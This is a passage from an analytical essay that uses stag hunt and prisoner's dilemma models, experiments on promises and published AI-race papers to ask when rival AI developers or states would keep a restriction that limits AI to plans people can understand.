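Keeping the rule is at least as good when *p*(*R* − *T*) is at least (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*). The lowest probability that satisfies this is the required confidence:

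*p*\* = (*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)]

A developer gains *R* − *T* by keeping the rule when its rival also keeps it, and loses *P* − *S* by keeping the rule when the rival does not. At *a* = 0.10, both are 0.025, so the developer needs 50 percent confidence that its rival will keep the rule. At *a* = 0.12, the possible loss is 0.040, four times the possible gain of 0.010, so the developer needs odds of four to one, or 80 percent confidence. The hunters in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example needed 75 percent.

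In the example, the two differences always add up to 0.05, because a larger position shift takes from one exactly what it adds to the other. The formula therefore reduces to

*p*\* = 15*a* − 1

between the two boundaries. Each extra hundredth of the total value that moves to a lone defector raises the required confidence by 15 percentage points. A developer that puts *a* at 0.07 needs only 5 percent confidence in its rival, while one that puts it at 0.13 needs 95 percent.

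Nobody can estimate a position shift to the nearest hundredth. Any figure is a judgement about how customers would respond to a better system, how long a lead would last and whether a patent or a network of users would lock it in. Treating *a* as a measurement makes the required confidence look more precise than it is. An analyst who can only narrow *a* to between 0.08 and 0.15 should report that this range covers an easy stag hunt, a hard one and a prisoner's dilemma.

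The rivals also make this judgement separately. Suppose one developer puts *a* at 0.10 and the other puts it at 0.14. The first would keep the rule if it expected its rival to keep it too. The second believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will defect whatever it expects the first to do. If the first developer knows this, it has almost no confidence that its rival will keep the rule, and it should defect as well. So a developer needs to estimate both the payoffs and how its rival sees them.

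Raising the absolute cost *c* makes the developers harder to reassure well before it turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. When *a* is 0.10, increasing *c* from 0.05 to 0.08 raises the required confidence from 50 to 71 percent. It reaches 100 percent at *c* = 0.10, the boundary of the prisoner's dilemma.

### More than two rivals

Adding rivals makes restraint harder to sustain if a single defection spoils it. Suppose there are *n* developers, and each of the others keeps the rule with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them keep it is *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which must be at least *p*\*. The table shows how high *q* must be, using the required confidence *p*\* from the two-party example.

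| Developers in all | *q* if *p*\* is 50% | *q* if *p*\* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 71% | 89% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |

With five developers, 90 percent confidence in each of the other four gives only 66 percent confidence in all of them. That is enough at *a* = 0.10 but not at 0.12. Adding developers may also change the payoffs, since a lone defector could take value from several rivals at once.

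Experiments suggest that group size affects the outcome. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) cites earlier work in which small fixed groups settled on the outcome that was best for everyone and large groups did not.

The calculation is pessimistic in two ways, though. First, it treats rivals' decisions as independent, which they would not be under the same treaty or the same inspectors. If the rivals all kept the rule or all dropped it together, 80 percent confidence in one would be 80 percent confidence in all, however many there were. Second, it assumes that one defection makes restraint pointless, which may not be true. In the general stag hunt defined in Carlsson and van Damme's *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (1991), the payoff from the risky choice rises with the number of players who make it. If restraint were still worthwhile when one of the four rivals defected,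 each rival would need to be only about 79 percent likely to keep the rule, instead of 95 percent. Whether it would still be worthwhile depends on the danger. If a defector's system could cause a worldwide disaster on its own, the others' restraint would protect very little.

### Risk dominance

A developer in a stag hunt who knows nothing about its rival might reasonably start by assuming that the rival is equally likely to keep the rule or drop it. Restraint is then the better choice if the required confidence is below 50 percent, and defection is better if it is above. In a symmetric game like this one, the equilibrium in which both developers make the better choice is called risk dominant, a term that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988.

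In the running example, mutual restraint is risk dominant from *a* = 0.067 up to 0.10, and mutual defection is risk dominant from 0.10 to 0.133. Both developers prefer mutual restraint across the whole range, so above 0.10 the equilibrium they prefer is not the risk-dominant one. Harsanyi and Selten at first gave priority to the equilibrium that all players prefer, because they thought rational players would not settle for an outcome that was worse for all of them. Harsanyi later changed his mind and proposed choosing by risk dominance alone.

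In *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People chose the stag more often when it was risk dominant, but risk dominance left a lot of the variation in their choices unexplained.

Charness's experiment shows how trust can decline. He had students in Barcelona play stag hunts in which the required confidence ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths, with a new randomly chosen partner in each of ten rounds. When they could not send messages, 55 to 60 percent chose the stag in the first two rounds, but only 35 to 40 percent did in the last two. Some groups that started with many stag choices continued to make them, while others that started with few soon stopped choosing the stag entirely. Developers who begin with modest trust in each other could keep cooperating or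 stop, and their first few observations may matter a lot.

### Whether a promise helps

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann challenged the idea that the developers could solve this problem by talking. The argument for talking is that if both prefer mutual restraint and it is an equilibrium, each could promise to keep the rule, and neither would then have a reason to break its promise. In Aumann's game, two players get 9 each if both choose the stag and 7 each if both choose the safe option. If they choose differently, the one who plays safe gets 8 and the other gets 0.

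A player who has decided to play safe gets 8 if the partner goes for the stag and 7 if the partner also plays safe, so that player wants the partner to expect a stag hunt. A player who really intends to hunt the stag wants the same thing. Both would make the same promise, so the partner can't learn from it which kind of player made it.

The argument is stronger for the two developers. At *a* = 0.12, a developer that plans to defect gets 0.465 if its rival keeps the rule and 0.325 if its rival defects too. Persuading the rival to keep the rule therefore gains it 0.14, fourteen times what a developer gains by keeping the rule when its rival keeps it too. A developer that plans to defect has some incentive to persuade its rival this way whenever the position shift is above zero and two defections are at least as dangerous as one.

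Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to keep the rule or drop it, and that a rival that means to keep it always promises to. A promise raises the developer's confidence to at least 80 percent only if no more than a quarter of would-be defectors would make it falsely. Aumann argued that they all have reason to make it, and if they all do, confidence stays at 50 percent.

This calculation assumes that the speaker has settled on a plan before making the promise. In reply, Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a message. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker does best by keeping it once they think the listener believes it. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing but, for Aumann's reason, not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accept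 the force of his argument but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt.

Farrell had earlier pointed out that the order of events matters. Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses an action before choosing a message. If the message comes first, the speaker can still respond to the trust it creates, and the outcome is less clear.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found partial support for Aumann. Each of their 160 volunteers in Manchester played one of two stag hunts through computer terminals. In one game, the safe option paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who intended to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. The other game had Aumann's structure. Without messages, people played the two games similarly, mostly choosing the safe option.

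When both players could announce their intentions first, most said they would choose the stag in either game. They kept that promise 87 percent of the time in the game without a motive to mislead, and 45 percent of the time in Aumann's game. Talk still helped a little in Aumann's game, raising the share of pairs in which both players chose the stag from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. But it also raised the share in which one player chose the stag and the other did not, from 27 to 47 percent. For developers, that split means one keeps the rule and is left behind.

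Charness found almost the opposite. In his main test, one player in each pair sent a written message before both chose. Of the 315 messages that promised the stag, 282 led both players to choose it. He also ran the test with the payoffs that Clark and colleagues had used for Aumann's game. Senders kept 89 percent of their promises, slightly above the 87.5 percent confidence required in that game. Trusting the promise was therefore barely justified in Barcelona, though it would have been a serious mistake in Manchester.

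Charness could not say for certain why the results differed. In Manchester both players sent messages at the same time by computer, while in Barcelona only one player sent a message, on paper. People in the two places may also have had different beliefs about what others would believe. The disagreement is a reason not to apply either figure to companies or states, which have far more at stake than students playing for about ten dollars.

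His test of Farrell's point about order is more useful here. When senders had to choose before writing their message, and everyone knew it, both players chose the stag in only 38 percent of cases. Some groups cooperated almost completely and others hardly at all. On the strictest statistical test, the results did not differ from those without messages. A developer that promises restraint after paying to train a model that reasons in internal states is in much the same position as these senders, so its promise deserves less weight than one made before the design is fixed.

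In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling explain why talk could help even though it is not self-signalling. They drop the assumption that each player is certain the other is rational. In their model, the simplest players choose at random, and players at each higher level expect to face someone one level below them. Players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying.

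A first-level developer expects its rival to choose at random. At *a* = 0.12, restraint would then bring it 0.380 on average and defection 0.395, so it plans to defect and says so if asked to announce a plan. But if its rival promises restraint, it believes the promise and keeps the rule, since restraint then brings 0.475 and defection 0.465. A second-level developer expects this response, so it does best by promising restraint and keeping the promise. Ellingsen and Östling find that in a stag hunt, two players who both reason at least this far reach the better outcome.

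The result relies on a first-level listener who takes promises at face value, which a suspicious rival may not do. It also relies on the speaker being in a stag hunt. The second-level developer keeps its word because doing so gains it an extra 0.01, and that gain disappears once it judges the position shift to be above 0.133. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of written message. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept about one promise in ten.

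## Setting the stakes of falling behind and of shared disaster

In the running example so far, a developer's payoff is only its share of the value. But a company that loses its share may also go bankrupt, and a state that falls behind may come under its rival's control. Winning may bring more than a larger share, and a disaster may be far worse than getting nothing. These stakes can change the game even if the comprehensibility restriction reduces capability by the same amount as before.

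### Fear, temptation and disaster in the running example

Let *f* be an extra loss for a party that keeps the rule while its rival drops it, and *w* an extra gain for a party that drops it alone. Let *h* be the harm that a disaster does to each party beyond wiping out its share, so that a disaster is worth −*h* instead of 0. All of these use the same scale as before, on which the total value is 1. The payoff for mutual restraint, *R*, stays at (1 − *c*)/2, and the others become

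*T* = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(1/2 + *a* + *w*) − *d*<sub>1</sub>*h*

*S* = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(1/2 − *a* − *f*) − *d*<sub>1</sub>*h*

*P* = (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/2 − *d*<sub>2</sub>*h*

The table changes one stake at a time. The absolute cost stays at 0.05 and the disaster risks stay at 0.25 and 0.35, as before, so *R* is 0.475 in every row.

| *a* | Added stake | *T* | *S* | *P* | Game | Required confidence |
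|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.325 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 0.10 | Party left behind loses 0.1 more | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.325 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 0.10 | Sole winner gains 0.05 more | 0.4875 | 0.300 | 0.325 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 0.14 | None | 0.480 | 0.270 | 0.325 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 0.14 | Disaster is worth −0.1 | 0.455 | 0.245 | 0.290 | Stag hunt | 69% |

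The loss from being left behind and the winner's bonus weaken restraint in different ways. The loss lowers only *S*, so it has no effect on a developer that is certain its rival will keep the rule. Raising *f* to 0.5 would increase the confidence a developer needs in its rival to 94 percent, but the game would still be a stag hunt, and good enough inspections could still sustain restraint. The bonus raises *T*, the payoff a developer compares with *R* when it trusts its rival. At *a* = 0.10, any bonus above about 0.033 makes defection the better choice even with that trust. Inspections alone can't fix that, but with a bonus of 0.05, penalizing a lone defector by more than 0.0125 would.

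A worse disaster makes defecting less tempting because a developer that defects alone also runs the risk. At *a* = 0.14, mutual restraint becomes stable again once *h* exceeds just 0.02. If *h* is above 0.55, a developer does best to keep the rule whatever its rival does. That last result depends on the second defection adding danger. If *d*<sub>2</sub> were no higher than *d*<sub>1</sub>, mutual defection would remain stable however bad the disaster.

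The claim that fear leaves the stag hunt intact depends on mutual restraint protecting both parties from being left behind. But two rivals that both keep a comprehensibility restriction are still competing, and one may come second. Suppose that whoever comes second loses an extra 0.1, and that each party's chance of coming second is 50 percent when both make the same choice but only 20 percent for a sole defector. At *a* = 0.10, *R* then falls to 0.425 and *T* only to 0.435. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each party has reason to defect to reduce its risk of coming second, even if it expects the other to show restraint.

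### Why published analyses disagree

Researchers have applied both games to the wider question of whether rivals will race to build more powerful AI. They reach different conclusions partly because they emphasize different stakes and partly because they disagree about whether restraint ends the contest.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries. Each chooses normal or accelerated development, and acceleration means putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches artificial general intelligence first, even if both choose normal development. It receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either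 accelerates, both incur a shared penalty, here called *K*, for dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *K*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*

and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if the inequality is reversed. The title mentions only one of these results, but the model allows both.

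The required confidence can be calculated from the model's payoffs. If its rival accelerates, a country that develops normally loses (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) compared with accelerating too. If its rival also develops normally, the country gains *K*, the shared loss, minus that same amount by not accelerating. The required confidence is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*K*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, then (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is 1.2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *K* is 1, a stag hunt that requires 80 percent confidence if *K* is 1.5, and a stag hunt that requires only 10 percent if *K* is 12.

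The result depends on the gap between coming first and coming second. A better prize and a worse defeat widen this gap equally, so in this model fear of defeat can create a prisoner's dilemma. The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so mutual acceleration is always stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

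*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, assumes instead that a mutual pause stops the contest and leaves both sides at 0. If one side builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, it may fail to control it, and then both suffer doom. If it succeeds, it gets the value of winning, *V*, and the other side gets the loser's payoff. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. Let *D* be the size of the loss from doom. Building alone is then worse than a mutual pause when the probability of doom exceeds

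*V*/(*V* + *D*)

The threshold is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on the loser's payoff, so fear of losing can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The harm from losing can still make the stag hunt very hard. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, then at a doom probability of 11 percent, just past the threshold, a side would need about 90 percent confidence that its rival would pause before pausing itself. At a doom probability of 20 percent, it would need 44 percent confidence, or 62 percent if losing were three times as bad. The essay is right that an agreement becomes possible at a fairly low probability of doom, but it is less certain that a nervous government would take the chance.

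Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by starting from the assumptions behind the case for racing. Advocates of an American project to reach superintelligence first assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival has reason to attack the project before it finishes. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

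Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 each if both race. (This reading assumes that the column player's payoff comes first in each cell of their table. In the usual order, restraint would be best whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state needs only about 11 percent confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect that even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement.

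In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States thinks that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States does not. A state that cares most about its own survival would consider subordination to a rival as bad as extinction, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Both examples are consistent with a trust dilemma. The shared dangers of racing make mutual restraint attractive, but the fear of subordination determines how much each state must trust the other before it holds back. That fear is small in the other example, which has payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0.

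*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combines several of these features in a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe in which everyone loses *C*. Pausing carries no such risk, and someone may still win safely after a mutual pause. The last variable, *σ*, is technological uncertainty. When it is high, a small advantage in capability has less effect on who wins.

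For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.30)(1 − *e*<sup>−0.15/*σ*</sup>) − 1

When the winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 and *σ* is 0.1, a pause between equal states is stable only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This ratio, *C*, has to exceed 8.9 before a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between those values the game is a stag hunt, and a state needs to be 79 percent confident that its rival will pause when *C* is 2, and 48 percent confident when *C* is 3. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the two boundaries to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as the decisive stake and allow it to exceed the value of winning. Capping it at that value would rule out a stable pause between equal states at *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1.

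In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, yet in the opening version of the game both do best by choosing sabotage. The prospect of military advantage drives this pessimistic result, and adding "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might provide, or the possibility of a preemptive strike, makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds accumulating risks that threaten everyone, such as misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous systems.

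Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give sabotage a different role. In their proposed strategy, the expectation of being sabotaged deters a state from trying to dominate its rivals with AI, much as the expectation of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat isn't credible. A credible threat would encourage restraint by making defection less profitable. In the running example, sabotage that cut a lone defector's position shift from 0.14 to 0.10 would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, provided it did not also start a war.

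These analyses are less contradictory than their titles suggest, because each model that includes a large enough shared disaster can produce a stable agreement. The models in which developers keep competing under restraint fit a comprehensibility restriction better, since the restriction limits how developers compete without stopping them. That makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely than the LessWrong essay's threshold implies. However, all of these models concern either racing to build AGI or superintelligence, or stopping altogether. Their thresholds don't carry over directly, because dropping one rule would usually shift a smaller share of the value and add less risk.

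### What a firm can lose and what a state can lose

A firm that falls behind can lose customers, staff and investors, and may eventually fail. Its owners would lose their investment, but they can invest elsewhere, and its staff can find other work. States fear military subordination, which may be permanent. They therefore likely face a much larger extra loss *f* than firms do, and need much more confidence in each other.

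That loss can be exaggerated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. They also report that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if they used superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A state persuaded by either argument would have less to fear from a rival that dropped the rule, and less to gain from dropping it first.

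Fear between states also has an effect that favours restraint. A state that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack, so the lone defector's risk of disaster includes a risk of war. Suppose this raises *d*<sub>1</sub> from 0.25 to 0.30 in the running example and leaves *d*<sub>2</sub> unchanged. At *a* = 0.14, *T* falls from 0.48 to 0.448, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a required confidence of 73 percent. This stability is uncomfortable because it depends on the same fear that makes each side quick to suspect the other.

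Firms are more likely than governments to ignore part of the harm from a disaster. Bankruptcy limits what a firm's owners can lose, however many other people are hurt, so for them *h* is close to 0. A government that cares about its citizens' lives would use a higher value. At *a* = 0.14, this difference alone can put two firms in a prisoner's dilemma and two states in a stag hunt.

Many disasters would not bankrupt the firm that caused them. Suppose a disaster would destroy only half of each firm's value, with the rest of the harm falling on outsiders. For the firms, this is the same as halving the probability of a disaster that destroys all of their value. The largest position shift at which mutual restraint is stable falls from 0.133 to 0.043. The danger to the world hasn't changed, but the game at *a* = 0.10 is now a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. Liability law can restore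 the stag hunt by making the firms pay for the harm to outsiders.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. In their account, computing keeps making automated work cheaper, while checking it still takes human time. Firms then profit from deploying systems that nobody has verified, keeping the gains while everyone shares the risk. Their argument covers the whole economy, but restricting AI to plans that people can understand depends on the same scarce human attention. Catalini and colleagues recommend public investment in checking as well as liability for firms.

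Firms may have a further reason not to hold back when a disaster would hit everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the danger rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe caused by another firm would hit them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

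The running example can reproduce this behaviour if a second defection adds very little danger. With *a* at 0.14, *d*<sub>1</sub> at 0.25, *d*<sub>2</sub> at 0.26 and the harm of a disaster, *h*, at 2, mutual defection is worth −0.15 to each developer, so both would be better off if the technology didn't exist. But keeping the rule while the other defects is worth even less, −0.23, so a developer that expects its rival to defect will defect too. The prize for being first matters here, but the race is so hard to stop because one developer's restraint barely reduces the risk it faces.

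Mutual restraint is stable for these two developers, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Because it would spare them such a terrible risk, restraint is worthwhile for each if it is at least 14 percent confident that the other will also hold back. This fits a more hopeful result in the NBER paper, where a firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may sincerely want regulation because a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure to keep up.

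A government can impose such a rule on its own firms and fine violators. No authority can do the same to powerful states, which have to rely on inspection, retaliation and each other's interests. A national rule also solves only part of the problem for a firm with foreign competitors. But few states can compete at the frontier, so an agreement between them needs fewer parties to trust each other.

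Treating a firm or a state as a single player also hides the individuals who make its decisions. Roussel and colleagues point out that American governments face an election every four years, which can favour short-term choices that are worse for the country. A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested a more personal motive: an ageing leader could live for a very long time instead of dying if superintelligence is built soon, which tempts that leader more than any national interest would. The essay's author replied that government leaders don't currently take this into account, but the heads of AI companies very well might.

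### When decision-makers doubt the disaster

All of the hopeful results depend on a danger that no one has observed at full scale, and people who don't believe in it will not be restrained by it. What matters for their choice is the probability they assign to a disaster, whatever the true one is. Without a winner's bonus, a developer that trusts its rival will keep the rule only if it thinks that

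*d*<sub>1</sub> ≥ (*a* + *c*/2) / (1/2 + *a* + *h*)

At *a* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.05, this gives the following minimum beliefs.

| Harm of a disaster, *h* | Lowest perceived *d*<sub>1</sub> at which mutual restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% |
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2.2% |

Someone with mild doubts may therefore still choose restraint if the disaster would be bad enough. A person who puts the risk at 5 percent would choose it when *h* is at least 1.9, or nearly twice the total value at stake. The LessWrong essay makes a similar point about the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, which is enough for an agreement if doom is at least 9 times as bad as winning is good. But their estimates concern advanced AI in general, while *d*<sub>1</sub> includes only the risk added by dropping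 a comprehensibility restriction. A leader can believe that AI is dangerous and still doubt that dropping the restriction would add much risk.

The 15 percent risk in the moratorium model has a similar weakness. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Deriving 15 percent from these answers requires judgement, and the respondents did not compare a world that keeps such a rule with one that drops it.

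The reply to the objection is that beliefs respond to evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that unrestricted systems are dangerous, in which case *d*<sub>1</sub> is 40 percent, and expects no added risk if they are not. Its overall estimate is 10 percent, so with *h* at 0 and *a* at 0.10 it would defect. Suppose also that the chance of a serious incident within the year is 50 percent if such systems are dangerous and 10 percent if they are not. If an incident happens, the developer should raise its belief in the danger to 62.5 percent and its estimate of *d*<sub>1</sub> to 25 percent, enough to make it keep the rule with a rival it trusts. If no incident happens, its estimate should fall to about 6 percent. Evidence can therefore weaken restraint as well as strengthen it, and a developer could not distinguish dangerous systems that give no early warning from safe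 ones.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. They also cite the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. These are evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence of how leaders would weigh it against a lead over a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump saying more recently, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

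Interested parties also influence leaders' beliefs about the other stakes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that large technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. If the campaign works, leaders will see more to lose from coming second and more to gain from coming first. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders may be underestimating China's restraint and demanding more confidence in it than the real stakes require.

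Both sides also have to see new evidence. At *a* = 0.10, a developer that estimates *d*<sub>1</sub> at 10 percent instead of 25 expects 0.54 from defecting alone and 0.475 from mutual restraint, so it defects. As with differing estimates of the position shift, a rival that knows this will defect too, even if it takes the danger seriously. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that the United States and China would need a common assessment of the risks and ways to share the information behind it.

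## Accounting for the front-runner's lead

Both developers in the running example have so far expected the same share of the value. Real rivals are seldom so evenly matched. A developer with better models, more customers or more computing power may expect well over half of the value as long as everyone keeps the comprehensibility restriction. Its rival expects less, and so has less to lose in a disaster.

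### Unequal shares in the running example

Let *v* be the share a developer gets when both make the same choice. Suppose the front-runner, or leader, has a *v* of 0.6 and the follower has a *v* of 0.4. The other numbers stay as they were, and a lone defector still takes the same position shift, *a*, from its rival, whichever of the two it is. The payoffs are then

*R* = (1 − *c*)*v*

*T* = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*v* + *a*)

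*S* = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*v* − *a*)

*P* = (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)*v*

The condition for stable mutual restraint, *R* ≥ *T*, becomes

*a* ≤ *v*(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *c*) / (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)

With *c* at 0.05 and *d*<sub>1</sub> at 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.267 times *v*. The leader therefore tolerates a position shift of up to 0.16, and the follower only about 0.107. Either could gain the same share by defecting, but the leader would risk 0.6 of the value and the follower 0.4.

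At *a* = 0.12, which was a stag hunt for equal rivals, the two developers are in different situations.

| | *R* | *T* | *S* | *P* | If the rival keeps the rule | If the rival drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.360 | 0.390 | Keep | Drop |
| Follower | 0.380 | 0.390 | 0.210 | 0.260 | Drop | Drop |

When both sides show restraint, only the follower gains by defecting, and it gains just 0.01. The leader can anticipate this, and because it does better by defecting when its rival does, it defects too. The leader then ends up with 0.39 instead of 0.57.

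A lead does not always make restraint harder. The lower boundary, above which a developer would respond to a rival's defection by defecting too, also depends on *v*. It is 0.08 for the leader and about 0.053 for the follower, so between those values only the follower would defect in response.

| Position shift | Leader | Follower | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.053 | Always keeps the rule | Always keeps the rule | Restraint |
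| 0.053 to 0.08 | Always keeps the rule | Matches the leader | Restraint |
| 0.08 to 0.107 | Matches the follower | Matches the leader | Restraint or defection |
| 0.107 to 0.16 | Matches the follower | Always drops the rule | Defection |
| Above 0.16 | Always drops the rule | Always drops the rule | Defection |

A lead makes mutual restraint easier to sustain when defection would move little value, but harder when it would move more. Equal rivals needed some trust in each other once the position shift passed 0.067. When one rival leads, neither needs any up to 0.08, because the leader keeps the rule whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching it. But mutual restraint becomes impossible at 0.107, compared with 0.133 for equal rivals.

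When *a* is between 0.08 and 0.107, the follower also needs more reassurance than the leader. At *a* = 0.10, the leader needs only 25 percent confidence that its rival will keep the rule, while the follower needs about 88 percent. Equal rivals needed 50 percent each. Inspections that reassure the leader could therefore leave the follower with far too little confidence.

The follower has less to lose than the leader only if all it can lose is its share of the value. A disaster that killed people would hurt both equally. With an extra harm from disaster, *h*, of just 0.04 for each developer, the follower would keep the rule at *a* = 0.12 if it trusted the leader. A follower that takes such harm seriously may be a safer partner than its small share suggests.

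### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

In the running example, a developer either keeps the rule or drops it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team can choose any level of safety. This range of choices suits a comprehensibility restriction, because a developer can apply it strictly, loosely or only to some plans.

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the system first. The system works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

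A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 after a disaster. If another team's system works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses a level of safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff from winning that way would be about *s* − Δ, since that is the chance that its system would work. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

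(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking a challenge, so it chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff, half of 0.4, if it lets the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.5, the follower could have won with a safety of 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3 rather than the 0.25 it would get from letting the leader win.

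The result is a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader takes the risk, but the pressure to do so comes from the follower. If both teams agreed to be completely safe, the leader would win and get 1, its best possible result. The follower would get 0.5, but it could win and get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. As in the running example at *a* = 0.12, only the follower has a reason to break the agreement.

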